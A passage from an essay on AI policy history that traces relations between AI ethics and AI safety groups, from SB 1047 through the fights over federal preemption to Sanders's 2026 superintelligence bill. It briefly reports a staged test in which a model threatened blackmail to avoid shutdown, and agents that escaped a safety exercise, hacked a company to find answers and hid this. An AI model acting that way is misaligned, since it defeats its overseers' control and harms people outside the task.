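The broader support arrived late, mostly when the bill was already on Newsom's desk. The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety* (2024) published letters from three organisations:

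- SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union, wrote that its members had already suffered from deepfake pornography and the theft of their likenesses. It called the bill "a measured first step".
- The National Organization for Women wrote that the disasters experts were warning about would fall hardest on vulnerable groups, including women. Its president, Christian Nunes, told The Verge that she saw the bill as part of a larger effort to hold big technology companies accountable.
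- Fund Her, which helps to elect progressive women in California, compared AI with social media, where lawmakers had acted too late to protect children. It also warned of a race to build "the first independent thinking AI".

The service workers' union SEIU and the Latino Community Foundation also backed the bill. More than 120 actors and producers asked Newsom to sign it, according to the National Organization for Women's *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill*.

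The Verge noted that SB 1047 did little about what these groups cared about most. A law on mass casualties would not help an actor whose face somebody had copied. SAG-AFTRA addressed this by also endorsing a separate bill on digital replicas, and Nunes had already campaigned against deepfakes. They were following Wiener's second answer by backing one law for catastrophe and others for the harms they knew at first hand. Their letters also show that people could take extinction or bioweapons seriously and still care about deepfakes.

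Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called SB 1047 "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. Ng, Li and Yann LeCun opposed it. Kohler and Klaus (2024) wrote in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that the fight exposed divisions within the AI community.

### Where the ethics researchers stood

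The clearest support for SB 1047 from the ethics side came from Accountable Tech, an advocacy group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies. It asked Californians to call their assembly members before the final vote. Over 7,300 people signed its petition to Newsom, and its campaign brought the governor some 550 emails and almost 100 phone calls. In the group's *Statement on Gov. Newsom’s Veto of California’s Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2024), director Nicole Gill, speaking for the organisation, called the veto a "massive giveaway to Big Tech companies". She said that AI was already threatening democracy, civil rights and the environment, and had "unknown potential for other catastrophic harms". She blamed the same companies for both the current and the potential harms.

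Sarah Myers West of AI Now was more reserved. She told ABC News that it was great to see a focus on "addressing and mitigating harms before they go into the market". She and Kak had asked for this in *Confronting Tech Power*. But she added that many current risks remained unaddressed, such as biased algorithms that set workers' pay or decide who gets health care.

AI Now reposted the passage on its website. Her colleagues probably agreed with it, but reposting it did not amount to the institute endorsing the bill. The August amendments weakened the part she had praised. Developers would still have had to test before release, but the attorney general could not have sued them for careless testing until a disaster occurred.

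Myers West and Lofgren had noticed the same gap but drew opposite conclusions. Lofgren wanted the bill shelved. After the veto she said that AI was "an issue that should be handled at the federal level", according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI* (2024). Myers West thought that Congress had "been kind of stuck", which left the states with an important role. They disagreed less about which harms matter than about whether the federal government would act. Myers West had the better evidence on that point, since Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by then.

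Véliz's summary of the amendments reads as a list of losses, and Marcus calls it a summary of "the damage". She evidently wanted a stronger bill. Marcus wanted Newsom to sign the weaker one, but Véliz does not say in her summary whether she did too.

No prominent ethics researcher is known to have opposed SB 1047 outright. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, probably came closest. He told Goldman that the aim of making developers more accountable was "definitely in line" with positions he and his colleagues had taken before. But he objected that the bill was drafted with a mistaken view of who trains large models. Public bodies, philanthropic organisations and coalitions of researchers might train them too, not only big companies, and their models help outsiders understand the technology. Hugging Face hosts open models, so it had an interest in the bill. Still, Jernite criticised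 how the rule was written and did not say that it was aimed at the wrong harm.

Gebru, Bender, Whittaker, Narayanan and Kapoor are not known to have made any statement for or against the bill. People stay silent about state bills for many reasons, and most of these five had never said much about California's legislature, so even Gebru's silence may not be the refusal that the TESCREAL paper seems to recommend. Lofgren's citation of Kapoor's paper does not show his view of the bill, since he had no say in how she used it. It is unclear where Deborah Raji and Margaret Mitchell stood.

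SB 1047's whistleblower protections might have interested Gebru and Mitchell in particular. The Markup traced the demand for such protections partly to Google employees who spoke out in 2021, after the company had pushed both of them out. The bill covered employees who reported a model capable of critical harm. An employee who warned, as "Stochastic Parrots" did, that a language model was absorbing racist text would probably have gained no protection.

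### A safety bill with progressive endorsers

SB 1047 is better described as a safety bill that progressive groups endorsed than as the work of an ethics–safety coalition. The duties it imposed covered only catastrophes. The ethics institutes neither sponsored the bill nor supported it early on. The performers' union and the women's groups wrote to Newsom after the legislature had passed it, when they could support the bill but no longer change its text.

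Economic Security California Action is the main exception. It sponsored the bill from the start and the bill included its concerns, so the safety side was evidently able to work on legislation with a group that had other priorities. Another exception is Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee. She had written the bill on automated decisions that Wiener mentioned to Lofgren, and she helped to add the whistleblower protections to SB 1047. Her office combined the two kinds of work well enough. But neither she nor the group worked in ethics research, and neither got provisions on discrimination or labour into the bill.

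SB 1047 had no provisions on present harms, so it could not show whether safety groups would bargain such provisions away, as an ethics researcher might have feared. In August, the bill's backers made concessions on enforcement, partly to satisfy an AI company. That should have bothered anyone who wanted binding rules, whichever harms concerned them.

After the veto, the sponsors promised in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) to keep working on safety legislation, and Wiener introduced SB 53 the next year. Some people on the safety side were already wondering whether to seek different allies. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast popular with effective altruists, asked on X whether those worried about x-risk should now join a "popular front" behind a single large bill that would also cover disinformation, AI ethics and the concerns of unions and actors.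 His question suggests that he did not think SB 1047 was such a bill.

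## State bills and the fight against preemption in 2025

SB 1047 contained almost nothing that ethics researchers had asked for, so most of them could ignore it. In May 2025, House Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, a form of federal override known as preemption. The ban was harder to ignore because it would have applied to laws on biased hiring software as well as laws on bioweapons. Ethics and safety groups could oppose it together without agreeing on which dangers matter most.

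### One clause, two kinds of law

A clause in the Republicans' budget bill would have barred states and cities from enforcing laws on AI, with limited exceptions. National Law Review's *U.S. House of Representatives Advance Unprecedented 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* quotes the clause as covering laws that regulate "artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 29 to 24 on 14 May, and the full House narrowly passed it on 22 May.

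The term "automated decision systems" covered the laws that mattered most to ethics researchers. These systems help decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care, and Colorado had passed a broad law on them in 2024. The Leadership Conference, a coalition of civil rights groups, warned senators that the ban would make Colorado's law unenforceable. The term "models" covered bills like SB 1047. No state had yet enacted a bill of that kind, so safety groups were mainly protecting bills they still hoped to pass, while ethics and civil rights groups could lose laws that states had already passed.

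Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had chaired the House's AI task force, said that critics had misread the clause and that states could still enforce any law that did not specifically target AI, including ordinary rules against fraud. Opponents of the ban answered that a regulator can't easily apply a general law to a system nobody outside the company understands, and that the ban would block the state rules that force companies to explain their systems.

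### Who signed together

Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, organised *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter that about 140 organisations signed as institutions and sent to Congress on 19 May. The group sent the Senate a similar letter in June and organised another in November, when Republicans tried again to preempt state AI laws.

| Organisation | 19 May | 25 June | 19 November |
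|---|---|---|---|
| DAIR | signed | signed | signed |
| Data & Society | signed | signed | signed |
| AI Now | – | – | signed |
| Encode AI | signed | signed | signed |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | signed | signed | – |
| The Alliance for Secure AI | – | – | signed |
| Future of Life Institute | – | – | – |
| Center for AI Safety | – | – | – |

Encode AI, formerly Encode Justice, co-sponsored SB 1047. Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbies in Washington for rules on AI, and The Alliance for Secure AI campaigns on the dangers of advanced systems.

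This went further than the 2023 brief on Europe's AI Act, which safety researchers had signed only as individuals. DAIR had now endorsed the same text as an organization that had sponsored SB 1047. But Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation were easy partners for an ethics institute, because both also campaigned on harms to children and consumers. Of the groups in the table, the two best known for warning about extinction signed none of the three letters.

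The text is mostly about present harms, including chatbots that have sexual conversations with minors, biased decisions about health care, and deepfake pornography. It also says that unregulated AI could help people attack critical infrastructure or produce biological weapons, two of the dangers SB 1047 had addressed. It does not mention extinction or loss of control, so people could sign it whether they thought those risks were fantasies or the most important issue in the world.

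Other groups wrote separately, often in addition to signing the Demand Progress letters. The Leadership Conference, for example, signed those letters and also sent its own. Encode helped to lead a coalition of children's advocates, which Common Sense Media (2025) put at 77 organisations on 21 May and Encode AI (2025) at more than 140 by 28 June. Data & Society and the Future of Life Institute both signed that coalition's final appeal to the Senate on 30 June, so the institute's absence from the Demand Progress letters does not show that either side refused to work with the other.

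AI Now did not sign the first two letters, but its co-director Amba Kak argued against the ban in Congress two days after the May letter.

### Kak and the "patchwork"

Supporters of the ban seldom used the distraction critique. It would have been awkward for them, since the critique is that extinction risk draws attention away from present harms, and the ban would have blocked many of the laws on those harms. They talked instead about a "patchwork" of conflicting state rules. In a letter of 9 June, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and other business associations counted more than 1,000 AI bills introduced at the state and local level that year. They argued that even states without rules would suffer, because companies would design a single national product to comply with other states' rules.

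Kak testified before a House subcommittee on 21 May, alongside witnesses from the Chamber, an investment firm and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The transcript is in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026). She began with harms that had already happened. A 14-year-old in Florida had killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot. Arkansas had used an automated system that cut home care for 4,000 disabled people, and Michigan had falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud using another.

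She then disputed the size of the patchwork. About half of the proposed state laws concerned deepfakes, she said, and many others required companies to tell people when AI was involved in a decision about them. In a press interview that the AI Now Institute reposted, she said that even the most sweeping laws that had passed, in California and Colorado, were mostly about transparency. Other laws targeted a few specific abuses, such as "revenge porn" made with AI.

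This is a good answer to the figure of 1,000, which counts bills introduced rather than laws passed, but a weaker one to the complaint about inconsistency. Adam Thierer of R Street pointed out that states were defining even "artificial intelligence" differently. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, came to support a federal moratorium after signing his own state's law. A small company might struggle with two differently worded transparency rules even if each was reasonable.

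Obernolte said he wanted to protect "two innovators in a garage", since large companies have enough lawyers to comply with everything. Kak replied to this kind of argument that small businesses also buy AI products. They can fall for exaggerated claims about a product, and when a model goes wrong, they often lack the information to find out why. She wanted the large developers to disclose their training data. AI Now and DAIR had made a similar argument about Europe's AI Act two years earlier.

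The patchwork argument supports at most a single national standard, which the clause did not contain. Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, agreed that a patchwork of state laws was bad for business and consumers but still opposed the ban. Obernolte wanted the ban to come before a national standard because he thought states with their own privacy laws had become the main opponents of a federal privacy law, and he wanted to prevent the same thing from happening with AI. He said he hoped the ban would last months rather than ten years, but nothing in the clause would have ended it early.

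Thierer argued that existing law is enough, a premise that executives had mostly left unstated in 2023. He noted that federal regulators and the Massachusetts attorney general had said that consumer-protection and civil rights laws already apply to AI. Kak answered that if general rules were enough, companies would not be releasing so many products that exploit children. She added that some harms can't be put right afterwards, however good the law is.

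Sean Heather of the Chamber of Commerce tried to support Thierer's premise with a case from New Orleans, where police had secretly used facial recognition in conflict with a city ordinance. He called this a failure of enforcement, because the rule already existed. But the ban would probably have stopped the city from enforcing that ordinance, because it was a local rule on facial recognition.

Thierer also cited Newsom's veto of SB 1047, and congressional Democrats' letters against the bill, as evidence that even Democrats feared state overreach. One of those Democrats, Zoe Lofgren, had objected that SB 1047 neglected discrimination and deepfakes. Thierer was now using her opposition to support a clause that would have blocked state laws on both, but he did not mention her reasons, so this was not quite industry borrowing.

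### The Senate vote

The Senate's version made federal broadband funds for states depend on their accepting the ban. In its June letter, Demand Progress called this "budgetary blackmail", and the signers said that no version of the moratorium was acceptable. In AI Now Institute's *The GOP Bill That Would Unleash AI Is Getting Closer to Passing*, Kak likewise called the ban "unconscionable on any timescale" because the harms were "no longer theoretical".

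At the end of June, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who was leading the effort, offered a compromise to Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican worried about child safety and privacy. The compromise would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted certain state laws, according to Inside Privacy. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reported that critics objected because the exemptions would not protect a law that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A law written specifically for AI might easily be found to place such a burden.

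The deal collapsed overnight. On 1 July, senators voted 99–1 for Blackburn's amendment to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against, according to Reuters' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025).

The 99–1 margin makes the result look more secure than it was. Cruz voted to remove the clause once he had lost, and the head of Common Sense Media told PBS that only hours earlier the ban had looked as if it might survive. The vote is also weak evidence for the power of an ethics–safety alliance. Governors, state attorneys general and parents' groups had objected too, and Blackburn shared their concerns. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who co-sponsored the amendment, spoke afterwards about robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming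 99-1 Vote*. The campaign was mostly about issues other than frontier models, though laws on those models benefited from it.

### The defence bill and the executive order

Three weeks later, Demand Progress and its allies wrote to President Trump because they had heard that his AI Action Plan would revive the idea. In November, the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Demand Progress gathered more than 250 organisations to oppose it. Their letter, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), was the first of the three in the table that AI Now signed.

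Safety groups ran their own campaigns against preemption. The Future of Life Institute said in *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025) that preemption would stop states from dealing with "job loss, harm to children, surveillance, discrimination, loss of control, and more". Its head of US policy compared AI companies with airlines, drug makers and sandwich shops, which all have to meet basic safety standards. Kak and Myers West had made nearly the same comparison in 2023.

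Americans for Responsible Innovation did not sign the November letter but organised other letters. MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* describes one from legislators of both parties. In another, which the group also published, whistleblowers and current and former staff of AI labs defended the state laws. One signer was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of superhuman AI. The signers wrote of "risks to children" and "deployment without adequate safeguards", phrases that could have come from an ethics researcher.

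Congress left preemption out again, and Trump turned to an executive order. A draft leaked on 20 November, and he signed the order on 11 December, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). According to EPIC's *Executive Order Outlines Concepts of Plan for AI Regulation*, the order directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directs the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws and try to withhold broadband money from the states that have them. EPIC, a privacy group that had signed all three Demand Progress letters, called the order the opposite of what the country needed.

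The order could not cancel a state law by itself, so it was weaker than the clause the Senate had rejected. A lawyer for the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law made this point to Bedayn in *Trump signs executive order to override AI regulations by states*. But a state might still drop a law to avoid a lawsuit or keep its broadband money. In *Fight Against Attempts to Block States from Regulating AI*, the AI Now Institute urged legislators to keep speaking out. The fight resumed in 2026 over a federal bill, the Great American AI Act, which Americans for Responsible Innovation describes in *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*.

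### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

While Congress argued about whether states should regulate AI at all, California passed a milder successor to SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (letter from Rep. Doris Matsui's office, 2025), exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

SB 53 followed a report by an expert group that Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed that bill, helped lead the group. The report did not endorse any particular bill. According to *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, SB 53 requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days. A company must also report if it catches a model lying about its safeguards in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The law creates no new liability for harm, but it protects employees who reveal critical risks and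 revives CalCompute, the public computing cluster proposed in SB 1047.

Encode AI and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill, as they had SB 1047. The Secure AI Project, a safety group, replaced the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm as a co-sponsor.

An ethics researcher could see some progress in the law, because companies must publish their safety plans, whereas Europe's AI Act lets them report privately to an agency. But the law is still about catastrophe. Kak had told the House in May that the states' transparency rules should be "the floor, not the ceiling", and she wanted disclosures that included training data and data centres' water and power use. A safety plan need not contain either, and it would not help someone rejected by a biased hiring tool.

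It is unclear whether the ethics institutes supported SB 53. In its press release, Wiener's office quoted Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about loss of control, and Bruce Reed of Common Sense Media, among others. It quoted nobody from AI Now, DAIR or Data & Society, but a press release is not a full list of supporters. The institutes' positions on New York's RAISE Act, a similar law on safety plans and incident reports, are also unclear.

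All three institutes signed the November letter against preemption, and by then SB 53 was law. They were therefore defending California's right to enforce it, along with Colorado's right to enforce its own act. Signing the letter didn't mean endorsing SB 53, since a group can defend a state's power to pass laws without supporting every law it passes.

### Whether safety groups returned the support

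If ethics groups were defending safety laws, an equal alliance would require safety groups to help with laws on present harms. Of the safety groups, Encode did the most to help in 2025. In July it helped lead another coalition letter, also signed by AI Now, against reviving the ban on state AI laws. The signers wanted companies to explain important decisions made by AI and people to be able to request a human review, especially in education, health care and employment. Ethics researchers had been making such demands for years.

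That letter asked for protections in general and did not endorse a bill. It is unclear whether the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety or the Secure AI Project backed any state bill on automated decisions that year. The institute's mention of discrimination in November shows that it was willing to use the issue in a campaign where its own priorities were also at stake. Support for a discrimination bill that did nothing about catastrophe would be better evidence of concern about discrimination itself.

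The fight offers some evidence on whether safety groups would trade away their partners' demands. By signing the June letter, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation publicly ruled out every version of the moratorium, including any that spared only the laws they cared about. This was a real commitment, but it wasn't severely tested. Safety groups had little to gain from Cruz's compromise, which was designed to satisfy people worried about children and privacy. There is no sign that he offered to exempt laws on frontier models.

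### Sacks accuses Anthropic

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's chief AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks was replying on X to a post by Jack Clark, one of the company's founders. Sacks also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

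Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Hoffman, an investor, defended Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the charge while stressing his agreement with Vice President JD Vance, according to the same article.

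Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, interpreted Sacks as dismissing talk of AI safety as "a mere commercial tactic", and called this a convenient line for accelerationists. Ethics researchers and their allies, including Bender and Lazar, had made a very similar charge in 2023. Ng and LeCun also made it that year, so Sacks need not have learned it from the ethics researchers.

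He also drew the opposite conclusion, complaining that states regulated too much. His claim about Anthropic's responsibility is hard to reconcile with Kak's testimony. If about half of the state bills concerned deepfakes, fear of catastrophe can't have been the main cause of the "frenzy".

No prominent ethics researcher is known to have answered Sacks directly. Someone may well have done so on social media or a podcast, so the apparent silence is not evidence of agreement or embarrassment. Five weeks after his post, three of the researchers' institutes, AI Now, DAIR and Data & Society, signed the letter defending the state laws he was complaining about. They could have signed it and still fully agreed with him about Anthropic's motives. Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving his White House job, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV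 for AI* (2026).

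## Refusals and joint campaigns in 2026

The 2025 letters against preemption did not mention extinction, so organisations could sign them without deciding whether the risk was real. Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist from Vermont, made the subject harder to avoid. He agrees with most AI ethics researchers about labour, privacy and the power of large companies, and shares many of their demands, but by mid-2025 he was also warning that people might lose control of AI. In September 2026 he unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than any human. Ethics researchers had already turned down executives who shared their doubts about extinction but not their demands, and Sanders was the opposite case.

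### A report on jobs

In the first week of December 2025, Sanders wrote in *The Guardian* of a "very real fear" that a super-intelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet, citing recent discussions with Geoffrey Hinton. Muldowney (2025) replied within days with *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom*, published in the newsletter of Bender and Hanna's podcast.

Hanna objected mainly to a report that Sanders's Senate committee had published in October, which predicted that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million jobs in ten years. The committee had relied on ChatGPT for the analysis and had not spoken to workers who might lose their jobs, but it had cited estimates by Elon Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, whom she counted among the "certified enemies of the working class".

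Muldowney still supported much of what the report recommended, including a 32-hour working week, a tax on robots and a doubling of union membership. At this stage the podcast's speakers and the senator wanted much the same laws for workers, but they disagreed about the senator's evidence and choice of experts.

A bad forecast can also hurt the workers it is meant to help. According to the LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse*, employers use the threat of replacement to make people accept lower pay and harder work. A senator who repeats an inflated forecast makes that threat more believable, even if he is arguing for a shorter work week.

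Gebru was harsher. By March, she had written on X that Sanders's job "seems to be lobbying for Anthropic". She was responding to his video about AI and privacy, a problem she agreed was real. When his supporters objected, she defended the remark on Mastodon as part of a longer argument about a "corporate psyop".

### The April panel

On 29 April 2026 Sanders hosted a 75-minute panel at the Capitol on the existential threat of AI. He said the richest people in the world were building "a runaway train with no brakes", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026). His guests were Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, David Krueger of the University of Montreal and two experts from Beijing, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. Pekingnology, a newsletter about China, reported that they compared AI to nuclear weapons and pandemics and wanted China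 and the United States to cooperate on it.

The first critics were political opponents of Sanders. Marc Andreessen and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, attacked him for including scientists from China, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). Sanders answered that if Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, scientists could sit down with each other.

Bender and Hanna (2026) objected for different reasons in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*. On 4 May they played clips of the panel on their podcast and mocked them with a guest, Nathalie Maréchal. Maréchal directs policy at an institute on the internet and democracy at Northeastern University, but was speaking for herself. Her essay "Tech Policy Is on the Front Line of Fascism vs. Democracy. Pick a Side" had come out that day in *Tech Policy Press*.

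Maréchal mainly objected that the panel blamed machines for what people do. In debates about nuclear weapons, she said, everyone understands that humans decide how many bombs to build and when to use them. The panel talked as if AI would make its own decisions, which excused the people who build and sell it. Hanna made a similar complaint about Krueger, who had described companies building systems that act without human oversight. She wanted to know who was connecting those systems to anything important.

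This is a useful question, and safety researchers could ask it too. But Sanders had blamed people when he described a runaway train built by the rich and powerful. Bender partly conceded this. She said Krueger did sound as if he was holding companies accountable, and guessed that this was how the doomers had won Sanders over.

Hanna and Krueger had both signed the 2023 brief that asked the European Union to impose duties on developers of general-purpose AI, and neither had to give up a belief about superintelligence to do so.

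Krueger said that AI had consistently progressed faster than people expected. Hanna replied that companies measure progress with tests that provide little evidence about real work. Her example was SWE-bench, a coding test on which the best score had risen from 2 per cent in late 2023 to 93.9 per cent. Bender suspected that the answers were in the training data. Both were right to be wary of the test, but a flawed test does not show that a model lacks the ability it is meant to measure. Bender went further and said that artificial superintelligence was "never gonna happen", but gave no argument for this in the episode.

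Tegmark had told Sanders about an experiment in which a model threatened to reveal an executive's affair to avoid being shut down. Bender dismissed it as "interactive fiction". The scenario was staged, and companies run such tests to learn what a model might do before anyone gives it access to real email.

### "The enemy of my enemy"

The episode contains the most explicit argument against an alliance that any of the critics made in 2026. Maréchal said that too many people in Washington had fallen for the idea that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. In her account, progressives saw that Sanders distrusted the AI industry and that effective altruists were quarrelling with the industry's right wing, and concluded that they should work with effective altruists. She thought money made this more tempting, because effective altruists were funding fellowships and think tanks and spending on congressional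 primaries.

People at progressive nonprofits had told her they could ally with safety groups, because the policies that reduce discrimination would also reduce existential risk. She said this was impossible "because the X-risk thing is made up".

That does not follow, since a duty to disclose training data works whatever its supporters believe. Maréchal had a better point about honesty. She said progressives would have to persuade safety groups that a civil rights measure would also help with "their Skynet fantasy", and would be making it up. But safety groups can judge for themselves what reduces existential risk, and some do not need persuading. Encode, for example, had helped lead a 2025 letter asking for human review of important automated decisions.

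Hanna said she agreed completely with Maréchal. But the year before, DAIR, where Hanna directs research, had joined safety groups in signing three letters against preemption. DAIR supports the podcast, but the hosts' opinions are not its formal policy, and in practice the institute had been more flexible than the hosts.

The three did not treat both camps as equally bad. Maréchal said that after listening to accelerationists, it could be refreshing to hear people with "something that kind of resembles a moral compass", and Hanna called that "a low bar".

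Hanna also argued that extinction talk takes "all the other oxygen out of the room". Her example was SB 1047, which she said had prevented policy on discrimination, labour protections and copyright. Bender agreed. Neither is known to have commented on the bill while it was before the legislature.

The record in California does not support this. As Scott Wiener pointed out at the time, legislators were considering other AI bills alongside SB 1047, including one on automated decisions. Hanna did not name a bill that SB 1047 had displaced. The hosts' other example also weakens their argument. To rebut Sanders's claim that senators had never seriously discussed the threat, they recalled that one of the Senate's nine AI Insight Forums was devoted to it. That does rebut him, but it also means that eight forums were left for other subjects.

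Near the end, the hosts turned to a *Washington Post* article by two employees of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments. The pair argued that blocking data centres would make AI "a tool of the wealthy elite". Maréchal paraphrased this as a request to pollute people's air and raise their electricity bills so that more people could pay companies to think for them.

This is a clearer case of co-optation than anything Nick Clegg or Andrew Ng said in 2023. The Palantir employees took a concern about inequality that the industry's critics often raise and used it against people trying to restrain the industry, but they did not use the distraction critique. The hosts recognised the tactic at once, but spent only a few minutes on it and most of the hour on Sanders.

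Gebru discussed Sanders again on 12 May, according to Blockchain.News' *Timnit Gebru Critiques TESCREAL Narratives* (2026). She reportedly argued that calling AI a god or a devil advertises AI companies, because both words imply that the companies have built something immensely powerful. The site pads its summary with remarks about business opportunities, so the wording may not be hers, but she made the same argument in interviews that autumn.

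Sanders did not change course, and in *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* he asked the U.S. and Chinese governments to work towards a treaty banning superintelligence. Bender had objected to the idea on the podcast because governments would be promising to control private companies, whereas nuclear treaties bind governments themselves. But the treaty on chemical weapons already obliges its members to stop private firms from making such weapons.

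### September

On 3 September Sanders announced he would seek a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in the development of advanced AI. He cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment. The agents tried to hide what they were doing and acknowledged to one another they were breaking their instructions, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*.

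The following week Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, estimated a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade. Members of Congress were alarmed. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quoted a House Democrat who wanted to "act with urgency".

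Tegmark had joked in April about a "Bernie to Bannon coalition", and on 15 September Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former strategist in Trump's White House, both appeared at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. The Future of Life Institute organised the event around 33 principles it had issued in March. The first is to keep humans in charge of AI, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren, a progressive Democrat, backed a pause the next day (Stan, *Hit the brakes*, 2026).

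It is unclear whether any of the ethics institutes took part. Some of their allies had a reason to stay away that did not depend on superintelligence. In May, Bender asked Maréchal what the most important issues facing humanity were, and Maréchal named the technology industry's takeover of the US government and the dismantling of liberal democracy. Someone who believes that will hesitate to join a campaign with Bannon, a former Trump adviser, whatever they think about AI. Maréchal did not make this argument, and said she did not know what Bannon believed.

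Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled their bill on 23 September. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes its main provisions:

- a permanent ban on any system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity
- a pause in developing the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules
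- federal approval before a company deploys an advanced system
- penalties of up to 20 years in prison for some violations

The approval requirement resembles the proof before release that Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West demanded of companies in 2023. Whether it would help people facing discrimination depends on the rules the new department writes. If the department considers only catastrophic risks, it could approve a biased model.

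If ethics researchers are right that superintelligence is impossible, the ban should do them little harm beyond taking up Congress's time. A better reason to doubt the ban is Gebru and Torres's point that nobody can properly test a system without a defined purpose. A court would have similar trouble deciding whether a system "exceeds human cognitive ability", since calculators already do so at arithmetic.

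The bill also makes it hard to see Sanders as a lobbyist for Anthropic, because it would stop the company from developing its most advanced models and could send people to prison. The case made at the launch was against both risking extinction and letting "a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules", an objection that an ethics researcher could have written (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, 2026).

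### The argument on the left

*Jacobin*, a socialist magazine, published four writers on the subject in just over two weeks, and they disagreed. In *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), Garrison Lovely argued that existential risks are real and that managing them means taking on the industry's concentrated power. Richard Seymour replied, in effect, that the industry was the source of the fear. He wrote in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment.

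Phillips (2026) answered this view the next day in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, naming Bender and Hanna as perhaps its most vocal proponents. Critics call the doomers' warnings "criti-hype", a term the technology scholar Lee Vinsel coined in 2021 for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the people selling it. Phillips grants that it is reasonable to suspect hype after cryptocurrency and the metaverse. Earlier predictions of doom from overpopulation, the millennium bug and a particle collider also did not come true.

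Phillips argues that in the story of the boy who cried wolf, a wolf does eventually come. False alarms make people slow to respond when it does, so they have to look at the evidence each time. Many of those asking for precautions do not profit from AI. Phillips cites Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned about risks to banks, and the British government's AI Security Institute, which has moved from ethical questions towards cyberattacks and catastrophic risks.

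This is a good reply to the claim about motive, since Bailey has no AI model to sell. It is weaker evidence of extinction risk, because a banking crisis would leave most people alive. Phillips accepts this and says that advanced AI could be far more dangerous than the sceptics admit even if it never threatens the species. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* takes a similar position and asks why society lets private companies take such risks at all.

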